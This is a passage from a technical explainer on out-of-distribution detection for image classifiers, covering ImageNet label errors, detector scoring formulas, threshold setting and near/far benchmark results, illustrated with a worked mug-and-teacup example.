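| Teacup | Cup | Cup | Correct |
| Teacup | Cup | Coffee mug | Recognition error |

Reviewers can't settle every case with a dictionary. WordNet has several entries for "cup", and ImageNet's class is based on the one for a kind of punch served in a pitcher. The panel relied on the validation pictures more than on dictionary definitions, and treated the class as ordinary cups. Kisel and colleagues describe a similar mix-up with "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for starting fires, although ImageNet's pictures for that class show sunglasses.

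A teacup is not an unseen class for a classifier with ImageNet's list, because "cup" covers it, but it is unseen for a classifier whose list has only mugs, bowls and teapots. If both label a teacup as a mug, the first has confused two listed classes and the second has made an out-of-list error. The panel's figures of 64.0% and 14.3% therefore depend on how finely ImageNet divides objects into classes. Deleting "cup" from the list would turn some confusions between listed classes into out-of-list errors, even if the classifier gave the same answers.

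### Why the test set understates the problem

These reviews are good evidence about the kinds of mistake that classifiers make, but they can't show how often unlisted objects cause errors in use. ImageNet's makers included each picture because they believed it showed a listed class. Even the chinchilla picture has a valid official label, "syringe", so the network could have given a correct answer, but it would have no correct label to choose if a user photographed only the chinchilla.

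Suppose 10% of the pictures a classifier receives show only unlisted objects, and it mislabels 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pictures, it makes 18 errors on the 900 that show listed objects. Unless it can decline to answer, which is the purpose of OOD detection, it also gets the other 100 wrong. Unlisted objects then cause 85% of its errors, compared with 14.3% in the panel's review.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with seven trained annotators, who could consult AI models' predictions. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed no object from ImageNet's list of classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier study of 625 classes, found no listed object in about 5% of pictures.

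The 3.8% amounts to 1,886 pictures, or nearly a third of all those with wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues leave them out when they calculate accuracy, since no answer from the list could be right. EVA-02, the best classifier they tested, scored 91.4% on the remaining pictures, making about 4,150 errors. If the 1,886 excluded pictures also counted as errors, they would make up 31% of all errors. The true number of unlisted objects may be higher, because the annotators preferred renaming a class to fit its pictures to discarding the pictures.

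Correcting the labels raised the scores of ordinary classifiers by at most 1.2 points and those of multimodal language models by 5 to 6 points. Volkov and colleagues did not sort the models' remaining errors by type, so the detailed breakdowns still cover only models from 2023 or earlier.

Some errors on objects outside ImageNet's list of classes count as correct answers. Kisel and colleagues found that every validation picture in the "canoe" class shows a kayak. ImageNet has no kayak class, so a classifier that calls a kayak a canoe is marked correct. They also asked an expert to check the weasel family, who found that only 2% of the "black-footed ferret" pictures showed that species, while 80% showed domestic ferrets, which also have no class.

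Luccioni and Rolnick had reached the same result for that class, with 98% of its labels wrong. They asked 20 specialists to check 13,450 pictures from ImageNet's 269 wild animal classes. The specialists judged 12.3% of the pictures mislabelled, 11.9% of the classes overlapping and 11.5% of the classes unclear. By contrast, Vasudevan's panel merged weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets into one class, so it accepted any of the four names for any of the four animals, though a biologist would count many of those swaps as errors.

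Wrong labels are especially common in tests built from models' failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that every model in a group had misclassified. About half the pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, and the study traced 5,646 of these to their originals. Beyer's raters had accepted none of the proposed labels for 39% of them, compared with 6% of the whole validation set.

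ImageNet-A may have the same weakness, since its makers also chose pictures that a network got wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of its 7,500 labels are wrong. Two different models gave the same answer for 3,541 of the pictures, and that answer differed from ImageNet-A's label 14.8% of the time. On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes, the models' shared answer differed from the corrected labels only 2.6% of the time, and the researchers attribute the difference to wrong labels in ImageNet-A. This assumes that when the two models agree, they are as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ordinary pictures. That is doubtful for pictures chosen to mislead networks, so some of the 433 may be mistakes shared by both models rather than wrong labels.

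## How out-of-distribution detectors score a picture

A classifier that always answers will mislabel every object whose class is not among its labels, so a developer who expects such objects needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to withhold some answers. Most detectors use the softmax probabilities, logits or features of a network that is already trained, though a few require training the network differently. No detector can be best for every kind of novelty, because each formula is based on an assumption about how unfamiliar pictures differ from familiar ones.

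### Scores from the output

The simplest score is the classifier's highest softmax probability, and pictures with low scores are treated as unfamiliar. It uses only the classifier's output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline for other methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The score works if unfamiliar pictures tend to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones, even when both are high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, but real digits usually scored higher, so the AUROC was 0.90.

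The top probability can also be low for a familiar picture, because softmax divides the total among similar labels. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives a photograph of a sled dog a logit of 12 for "Siberian husky", 12 for "malamute" and far less for everything else. The top probability is only 0.5, although the classifier has strong evidence for a dog. An unfamiliar object with one logit of 6 and the rest very low would score close to 1. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the highest logit itself as the score, which would be 12 for the dog and 6 for the object. This method relies on familiar pictures producing a larger top logit than unfamiliar ones.

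Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits:

log-sum-exp = ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

They call the negative of this number the energy, so familiar pictures should have low energy. The sum inside the brackets is the denominator of softmax, which leads to a simple relation between the scores:

ln(top probability) = top logit − log-sum-exp

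Familiar pictures tend to have high values of both terms on the right, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number whose top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but whose log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11. Logits of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 give the same probabilities as −6.0, −9.0 and −9.5, but their log-sum-exp values are 4.08 and −5.92.

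Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar pictures because it raises the logit of the correct label. Ordinary training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it, because it doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, which is the information that energy adds to the softmax probabilities.

Energy can also be misleading when there are many labels. With 1,000 labels, a picture with a logit of 0 for every label has a log-sum-exp of 6.9. A picture with a logit of 6 for one label and −5 for the others has a log-sum-exp of only 6.0, so the detector scores it as less familiar, although the classifier singled out a label only for this second picture.

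An older method, ODIN, still applies softmax but first divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. With a large T, such as 1,000, the probabilities are nearly equal, and their small differences depend mainly on how far the top logit is above the average of the others. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) computes this average gap directly, on the grounds that unfamiliar pictures produce logits that are closer together. Raising the second-highest logit therefore makes a picture score as less familiar by this method but more familiar by log-sum-exp.

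ODIN also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, then scores the altered picture. This usually raises the scores of familiar pictures more than those of unfamiliar ones. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* suggests that a familiar picture may have more typical examples of its class close by, which would make its score easier to raise. ODIN is harder to use than the scores above because it needs some unfamiliar pictures to choose T and the size of the pixel change.

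### Distances between features

A feature-based detector measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies. The developer first averages the features of each class's training pictures to get a class mean, μ꜀. The next step is to subtract from each picture's features the mean of its own class, and to calculate a covariance matrix, Σ, from the differences. This matrix records how much each feature varies within the classes and which features vary together. If a new picture has features h, its squared distance from class c is

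d꜀ = (h − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ꜀)

and its score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A difference of 1 in the first feature adds 1/4 to the squared distance, while a difference of 1 in the second adds 1/0.25, or 4, because such a difference is much more unusual there.

This method needs the training features and their labels. It also assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same shape and size for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such classes lead to softmax probabilities. But other structures can too, so a softmax network's features need not be Gaussian.

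Mahalanobis distance often works badly on near-OOD pictures. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why by splitting the squared distance into a sum over independent directions in feature space. They used a network trained on CIFAR-100 and treated CIFAR-10 pictures as unfamiliar. The unfamiliar pictures were clearly farther out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. Distances in the other directions were similar for both sets of pictures, and including them in the sum obscured the difference.

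The relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues subtracts a second distance, d₀, from the distance to each class, d꜀. The developer computes d₀ by fitting one Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their labels. The score is the smallest value of d꜀ − d₀. In any direction where the classes all have about the same mean and spread, the two distances nearly cancel. When Ren and colleagues simulated data in which only one feature separated familiar from unfamiliar examples, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1. The score is a density ratio, which compares how likely the features are under one class with how likely they are under the training data as a whole. Because the second density also comes from familiar data, it does not describe any particular novelty.

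Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found another problem with the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared features). In one strong ImageNet network, this length varied far more within and between classes than the Gaussian model allows. Pictures with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector could accept them as familiar.

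Their solution is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

This keeps the vector's direction and discards its length. It brought each class's spread in that network closer to the shared covariance. One network that already fitted the Gaussian model well did not improve, which supports the researchers' explanation.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the Gaussian assumption. They tested their network's features for each class and found that these were not normally distributed. Their detector divides the features by their length, then finds the distance from the new picture to its k-th nearest training picture. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. With k above 1, a single odd or mislabelled training picture cannot make every new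 picture near it look familiar.

A detector that measures distance to individual training examples allows a class to have any shape, or to consist of several separate clusters. It still relies on unfamiliar pictures lying far from those examples, and it has to store the examples' features. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures and a network with 2,048 features, that is about 2.6 billion numbers. Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and one covariance matrix.

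### Scoring the mug, the cartoon and the teacup

Suppose the classifier of mugs, bowls and teapots uses just two features, and the class means are (3, 0) for mugs, (0, 3) for bowls and (−3, 0) for teapots. Both features have a variance of 1 within each class and vary independently, so the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance. The photographed mug has features (3.1, −0.2), the cartoon mug (1.2, 0.9) and the teacup (2.6, 0.4). All three are closest to the mug mean. The teacup's squared distance from that mean is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and the cartoon mug's is 1.8² + 0.9² = 4.05.

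| Picture | Top probability | Log-sum-exp | Squared distance | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed mug | 0.985 | 6.02 | 0.05 | Accept |
| Cartoon mug | 0.63 | 2.96 | 4.05 | Accept |
| Teacup | 0.93 | 4.08 | 0.32 | Reject |

A high probability, a high log-sum-exp or a low distance counts as familiar. The teacup is more familiar than the cartoon on all three scores, so no threshold on any of them accepts the cartoon and rejects the teacup. Adding the scores together wouldn't help, because the cartoon does worse on every one.

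The refined distances put the three pictures in the same order. If the three classes are equally common, the single Gaussian for relative Mahalanobis distance has its mean at (0, 1) and variances of 7 and 3. The relative distances are −1.80 for the photographed mug, −0.77 for the teacup and 3.84 for the cartoon. If the detector uses only the direction of the features, the teacup is 9 degrees from the mug mean and the cartoon is 37 degrees from it.

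These numbers are invented, so they show only that the problem can occur, not how often. Better features could solve it without changing the formula. Suppose the network had a third feature, rim thickness, with a variance of 1, and that the teacup differed from the average mug by 3 on this feature while the cartoon matched it. The teacup's squared distance would rise to 9.32, above the cartoon's 4.05, and any threshold between the two would flag the teacup and accept the cartoon. But a network trained only to separate mugs, bowls and teapots is unlikely to learn this feature.

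### Combining features with logits

Logits leave out some of the information in the features. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the features can change in ways that leave every logit the same, and a detector that uses only logits will miss those changes. But a detector that uses only features may ignore which combinations of them matter for the known labels.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two by adding an artificial label for unfamiliar pictures. They first find the directions in which the training features vary most, and treat these as the space that familiar pictures occupy. For a new picture, they calculate the part of the feature vector that lies outside this space, called the residual, and measure its length, r. They then multiply r by a constant, α, to get a "virtual logit" on the same scale as the real ones. The constant is the average top logit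 of the training pictures divided by their average residual length. The score is the softmax probability of the artificial label:

ViM = exp(αr) / [exp(αr) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

If the training pictures have an average top logit of 6 and an average residual length of 2, α is 3. A photographed mug with a residual of 2 and a log-sum-exp of 6.02 then scores about 0.50, which is quite normal for a familiar picture. A teacup with a residual of 2.5 and a log-sum-exp of 4.08 scores 0.97.

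ViM gives the same ranking as αr minus log-sum-exp, so it is the energy score plus a term for the residual. In the mug example, the teacup would rank as less familiar than the cartoon only if its virtual logit were more than about 1.1 higher than the cartoon's. That could happen if teacups produced unusual features and cartoons did not, but a cartoon's flat colours and thick outlines might well produce a large residual too.

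### Reshaping the features

*ReAct* (2021) describes a method that changes the features before the network computes its logits. It replaces any feature above a limit c with c:

new feature = min(feature, c)

The network then calculates the logits from the new features, and the detector applies another score to them, such as log-sum-exp. The developer sets the limit, c, from familiar pictures. If c is the 90th percentile of their feature values, the limit affects the highest 10%.

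Some detectors cap each feature at a limit c, on the reasoning that unfamiliar pictures sometimes produce a few abnormally large features, which can make a logit high even when the other features are small. Suppose a logit is the plain sum of three features. A familiar picture has features of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.7, and an unfamiliar one has 4.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so both have a logit of 5.0. With c = 2, the familiar picture keeps its logit of 5.0 and the unfamiliar one drops to 2.5.

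ASH, short for activation shaping, removes the smallest features instead, often 90% of them. In the example above, keeping only the largest feature reduces the familiar picture's logit to 1.8 and the unfamiliar one's to 4.5, so removal alone would wrongly score the unfamiliar picture higher. One version of ASH then multiplies the remaining features by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the features before and after the removal. The familiar picture lost a larger share of its total, so it gets a larger multiplier, and the logits become about 29 and 14. Both methods separate the pictures because the familiar one's activity is spread over many features, while the unfamiliar one's is concentrated in a few.

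That pattern depends on the network. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks and found that this version of ASH accepted an average of 91% of unfamiliar pictures at the usual threshold, compared with 53% for the energy score. This is probably because features in many newer networks can be negative, so a small value no longer means that a feature is inactive.

### Giving the classifier an "unknown" answer

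OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2015, replaces the softmax step of a trained network with one that can return "unknown". As RBC Borealis explains, OpenMax first averages the logits of each class's correctly classified training pictures. It then measures how far those pictures' logits lie from the average and fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians often use for extreme values, to the distances. For a new picture, OpenMax reduces the highest logits. The reduction is larger if the picture is unusually far from the class average, and larger for the top-ranked label than for the next ones. The total amount removed becomes the logit for "unknown", and softmax then runs over all the logits, including the new one.

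Suppose the average mug has logits of 6.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The teacup's logits are 2.1 away from this average, and the cartoon's are 3.5 away. Suppose also that OpenMax changes only the top logit, and that the fitted curve leads it to remove 40% of that logit for the teacup and 80% for the cartoon. This gives the following results.

| Picture | New logits (mug, bowl, teapot, unknown) | Probability of "mug" | Probability of "unknown" |
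|---|---|---|---|
| Teacup | 2.4, 1.0, 0.5, 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Cartoon mug | 0.5, 1.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The classifier wrongly labels the teacup "mug" and the cartoon "unknown". OpenMax relies on unfamiliar pictures having unusual logits for their predicted class, but here the cartoon has unusual logits and the teacup doesn't.

A developer can also add an "unknown" label and train the network as usual, using examples of other objects for that label. This can help it learn features that separate those objects from the known classes. A network trained with teacups as unknowns may learn to reject them, but it may still call a measuring jug a mug if the examples include no jugs. Some researchers therefore generate artificial examples. RBC Borealis describes a method that produces pictures that resemble the training data but that a classifier labels with low confidence, then uses them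 to train the extra label.

### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure uses sample outliers without adding a label. It trains the network to give the correct label to familiar pictures and equal probabilities to the outliers. With n labels, the quantity to minimise is

−ln p(correct label), averaged over familiar pictures, + λ × [−(1/n) Σ ln p(k)], averaged over outliers

where λ sets the weight of the second part. With three labels, that part is smallest when each probability is one third, and its value is then 1.10. For the teacup, with probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03, it is 2.24, so training on teacups would push the network towards a less confident answer. After training, the developer can use the top probability as the score. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that varied outliers are often easy to collect in large numbers, and cite earlier evidence that training on them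 helps with new kinds of anomaly.

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy. They choose two limits and penalise any familiar picture whose energy is above the lower limit and any outlier whose energy is below the upper one. The penalty is the square of the difference between the picture's energy and that limit. Suppose the limits are −5 and −3. The photographed mug's energy is −6.02, so it has no penalty. If cartoons are among the familiar pictures, the cartoon's energy of −2.96 gives a penalty of 2.04², or 4.2. If the teacup is one of the outliers, its energy of −4.08 gives a penalty of 1.08², or 1.2. Training would then correct this classifier by lowering the cartoon's energy and raising the teacup's.

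The result depends heavily on the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that a network that perfectly minimises the average of this loss ranks pictures in the same order as the best possible classifier for telling familiar pictures from the sample outliers. With limits of −5 and −3, the network's negative energy would be 3 + 2q, where q is the probability that the picture comes from the familiar data rather than the outliers. If the outliers contain no teacups, a picture of a teacup may not get a low q.

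An ensemble can detect unfamiliar pictures without needing sample outliers. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If one network gives a picture probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the highest average is only 0.475. Such disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar picture even when each network classifies it confidently. But if every network has learned to recognise mugs by their handles and ceramic shine, they may all classify the teacup as a mug with high confidence. Training and running an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation as using one network. RBC Borealis mentions a variation in which the developer uses sample outliers to train the networks to disagree.

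### New scores from 2026

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) measures how much a picture would add to the diversity of a class. It uses the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct items in a collection. The version used for each class is 1 divided by the average squared cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, taken over every pair, including each vector with itself. The result is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and N if there are N vectors all at right angles to each other.

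Suppose the mug class has two training pictures, both with features pointing along (1, 0), so its diversity is 1. Adding a third vector in the same direction leaves the diversity at 1, while one at right angles raises it to 1.8. The teacup raises it to 1.01 and the cartoon to 1.19, so the teacup again looks more familiar. For the full score, Pasarkar and Dieng calculate the change in diversity for several of the most probable labels and give the more probable ones greater weight. They can also subtract a similar measure for the training set as a whole. As a shortcut, they can store one main direction and its strength for each class instead of every training picture. The method does not require Gaussian classes, but it has constants to tune.

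Lee and Kang removed the constants from a distance score. Their VarRatio uses the Mahalanobis distances from a picture to all the classes, after dividing the features by their length:

VarRatio = ln(smallest distance) − ln(variance of the distances)

A familiar picture should be very close to one class and at varied distances from the others, which gives a low score. An unfamiliar picture may be about equally far from every class, so the variance of the distances is small and the score is high. An earlier method subtracted a multiple of the variance from the smallest distance, but the right multiple depends on the scale of the features. With logarithms, changing that scale adds the same amount to every picture's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

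Without the division by length, the teacup in the mug example has squared distances of 0.32, 13.52 and 31.52 and a score of −6.2. The cartoon has squared distances of 4.05, 5.85 and 18.45 and a score of −2.3. The extra information about bowls and teapots makes the cartoon look even less familiar, because it is nearly as close to the bowl mean as to the mug mean.

### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar pictures, since they don't know what else will turn up. They score familiar pictures that the network did not train on and choose the threshold that accepts a fixed share, usually 95%. With 1,000 such pictures and the log-sum-exp score, the threshold goes just above the 50th lowest value. Training pictures are a poor choice because networks tend to give them unusually high scores. A small sample is also unreliable, since with only 200 pictures the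 true acceptance rate could easily be three points above or below 95%.

The method controls false alarms but doesn't limit how many unfamiliar pictures get through. Suppose a system receives 10,000 pictures a day, of which 100 show unlisted objects. If its detector correctly flags half of these 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it flags 50 unfamiliar pictures and 495 familiar ones. Only about one in eleven flagged pictures is unfamiliar. Accepting 99% of familiar pictures would reduce the false alarms to 99, but the detector would probably miss more of the unlisted objects.

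The sample also has to resemble the images the system will receive. If it contains only photographs, the detector may flag most cartoons, and the false alarm rate will rise above 5% once users upload them. Including cartoons in the sample keeps the overall rate at 5%, but it can lower the threshold so far that the detector accepts teacups.

A detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar pictures overall can flag some classes much more often than others. Müller and Hein checked which classes the flagged ImageNet pictures came from at the 95% threshold. The pictures came from 634 of the 1,000 classes when the features were not divided by their length, and from 728 when they were. If every picture had the same chance of being flagged, the figure would be around 900. Users who often photograph objects from the worst-affected classes would therefore see a false alarm rate well above 5%.

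Some detectors have other constants to set, such as ODIN's temperature, and familiar pictures may not be enough for choosing them. Lee and Kang found that tuning a single constant on a separate set of unfamiliar pictures did not make the detector look better than it was on other unfamiliar data, whereas fitting many constants at once did.

### What to do with a flagged picture

A system can withhold its label from a flagged picture, which suits a photo app where a missing tag does little harm. It can also switch to a cautious default, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a conservative fallback in the case of a car. The car might slow down, for example. A medical system might instead pass the picture to a specialist. This takes more of people's time, so it is practical only if the rate of false alarms is low enough. At one minute per picture, a person would need about nine hours a day to review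 the 545 flagged pictures in the example above.

The system can also store flagged pictures for people to label later. If many of them turn out to be teacups, the developer can add a teacup class. If the classifier uses Mahalanobis distance, this requires no retraining, as Lee and colleagues show. The developer averages the features of the labelled teacups to get the new class's mean and updates the shared covariance. However, if the network's features don't separate teacups from mugs, the two means will be close together and the classifier will often confuse the classes. The stored collection will also lack the teacups that most resemble mugs, because the detector never flagged them.

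## Tests of detectors on distant and neighbouring classes

Researchers test a detector by training a classifier on one set of classes, then showing it new pictures of those classes mixed with pictures of other classes. The results depend heavily on which other classes they choose.

### How benchmarks choose unseen classes

Early tests used an entire second dataset as the source of unseen classes, such as house numbers for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) argue that simple pixel statistics can separate house numbers from photographs of objects, so a detector can pass this test without responding to what the image shows. Datasets also differ in how their makers collected the pictures, and a detector may respond to those differences. Some supposedly unseen classes were also in the training data. Tiny ImageNet,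 a common test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which CIFAR-10 also has.

Ahmed and Courville recommend training on all but one class of a dataset and testing on the missing class, then repeating this for every class. This way, the known and unseen pictures come from the same source. For a harder test, they propose small groups of similar ImageNet classes, such as six kinds of spider, where a network trained on five would have to flag the sixth.

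Most recent work treats ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones. OpenOOD v1.5 has five test sets for them.

| Test set | Pictures | Source of unseen classes | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | ImageNet-21K classes close to the known ones in WordNet | Near |
| NINCO | 5,878 | Chosen by hand, with pictures checked for known objects | Near |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Photographs of wild species | Far |
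| Textures | 5,640 | Surface patterns, such as stripes | Far |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Chosen by hand from a large general collection | Far |

An older test set, ImageNet-O, also draws on ImageNet-21K, the full collection of about 21,000 classes that contains the usual 1,000. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that one of ImageNet-O's classes is "pastry dough", although "dough" is a known class. A detector that accepts a picture of pastry dough therefore loses points for a reasonable decision. The pictures in NINCO and OpenImage-O come from outside ImageNet, so a detector might flag them for how they look instead of what they show.

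Yang and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-OOD, to reduce both problems. They started from ImageNet-21K, whose pictures were all collected in the same way. They removed the known classes and every class above or below one of them in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all organisms, because WordNet mixes scientific groups with everyday ones. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet does not link the two.

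Next they dropped classes that a network might reasonably treat as part of a known category. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned only to separate animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat counts as a new class. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by sight, and six more hours removing mislabelled pictures. This left 31,807 pictures of 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

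The selection makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. For instance, Yang and colleagues excluded violas because labellers confuse them with violins, a known class. A classifier is likely to make the same mistake.

### Scores on near and far classes

Lee and Kang ran 11 detectors under the same conditions on 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives average results for six of the detectors. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the FPR@95.

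| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.77, 73% | 0.85, 54% | 0.78, 79% | 0.75, 84% |
| Energy | 0.72, 73% | 0.79, 57% | 0.79, 78% | 0.77, 82% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76, 77% | 0.90, 44% | 0.78, 79% | 0.80, 74% |
| ViM | 0.77, 73% | 0.91, 38% | 0.75, 84% | 0.81, 71% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80, 64% | 0.92, 34% | 0.75, 82% | 0.81, 69% |
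| VarRatio | 0.82, 60% | 0.94, 29% | 0.77, 81% | 0.83, 69% |

Lee and Kang gave nearest neighbours and ViM an advantage by choosing those detectors' constants on the test sets.

Every detector does worse on ImageNet's near classes than on its far ones, partly because OpenOOD v1.5 sorted the sets by difficulty. On CIFAR-100, where the near sets are other everyday objects, only detectors that use features do worse on the near sets. Detectors that use the top softmax probability or energy do slightly worse on the far sets (digits, house numbers, textures and scenery), so an image that looks unrelated to the known classes can still get a confident label.

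The best detector on ImageNet's near classes still accepts 60% of the unseen pictures. Performance also varies widely between networks, which averages don't show. The energy score's AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across ImageNet networks.

The ranking of detectors can change with the test set, even on a single network. In OpenOOD v1.5's results for a standard ResNet-50, ViM beat the top softmax probability on far classes, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.85, but lost on near classes, with 0.72 against 0.76. A developer who expects near classes, such as teacups, should therefore not choose a detector by its score on far ones, such as textures.

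### New objects or new styles

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD to find out how much of the newer detectors' advantage comes from recognising new classes. They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns below show ordinary tests, with ImageNet photographs as the familiar pictures. In the last two, the familiar pictures show known objects in new styles, from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the unfamiliar ones are ImageNet-OOD photographs. All values are AUROCs.

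| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Top logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.418 |
| Top cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.363 | 0.380 |
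| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

ASH beat the top softmax probability by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but fell slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD. The best detector on ImageNet-OOD, which uses the angle between a picture's features and a label's weights, beat the top softmax probability by less than one point. Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier gains came largely from differences in appearance between the datasets. However, the two test sets also contain different classes, so this comparison alone cannot prove their conclusion.

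The last two columns are stronger evidence. Every detector scored below 0.5, which means it usually rated a drawing of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unseen one. This is the same problem as in the example of the cartoon mug and the teacup, but with real pictures. The nearest-neighbour detector ranked the sketch and the photograph in the wrong order about three times in four.

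Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors flagged renditions more readily only because the renditions were further from the training pictures. Using a separate network trained without labels on another collection, they grouped the renditions and the ImageNet-OOD photographs by distance from the closest ImageNet picture. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct still flagged renditions more readily than photographs of new classes.

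Small changes to a photograph could also have a large effect on a detector's score. A ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich with almost complete confidence, and ViM rated the picture as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in, the network still classified the picture as an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM rated it as more familiar than only 62% of those images.

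They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights, which had no familiar classes. The detectors still tended to flag blurred pictures and accept noisy ones, while their results on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 0.5. Some of the detectors' response to appearance therefore comes from the design of the network and the score, not from training.

These results cover nine detectors from 2023 or earlier, and only convolutional networks. Lee and Kang's VarRatio beat the top softmax probability by five points on near classes, in tests on networks of several designs. SSB-hard makes up half of that average and draws on the larger ImageNet collection, so a change in the pictures' source is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But Lee and Kang did not test VarRatio on renditions.

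Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag changes in appearance. Ahmed and Courville want detectors to ignore the camera and compression and respond only to the object. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) argues that a warning can be useful even when the class is known, since flagging an image may be easier than classifying it correctly. Its benchmark, BROAD, rewards detectors for flagging damaged photographs, computer-generated pictures, deliberate attacks and pictures that show two known objects, as well as new classes. A detector that flags every blurred mug therefore does well on BROAD but badly on a test that counts blurred mugs as familiar.

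Detectors designed for new classes performed unevenly on other kinds of shift. On a transformer network, ViM had an AUROC of 0.96 on new classes, 0.80 on damaged photographs, 0.68 on pictures of two known objects and 0.61 on computer-generated pictures. Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined several scores by modelling how they vary together on familiar pictures. The combination averaged 0.84 over the five kinds of shift on that network, compared with 0.78 for the best single score.

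### Whether better classifiers detect new classes better

In 2022 Sagar Vaze and colleagues, who also made SSB-hard, reported that networks with higher accuracy on known classes were better at detecting new ones. If this held generally, developers could improve detection by making the classifier more accurate. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, point out that the evidence came from networks of many different designs. A larger or better-designed network might improve both accuracy and detection without one causing the other.

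They therefore kept the design fixed and compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They ran 21 detectors on each network, using eight sets of unfamiliar pictures. Among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50, detection tended to improve with accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. It was −0.08 among the more accurate networks and 0.04 across all 56.

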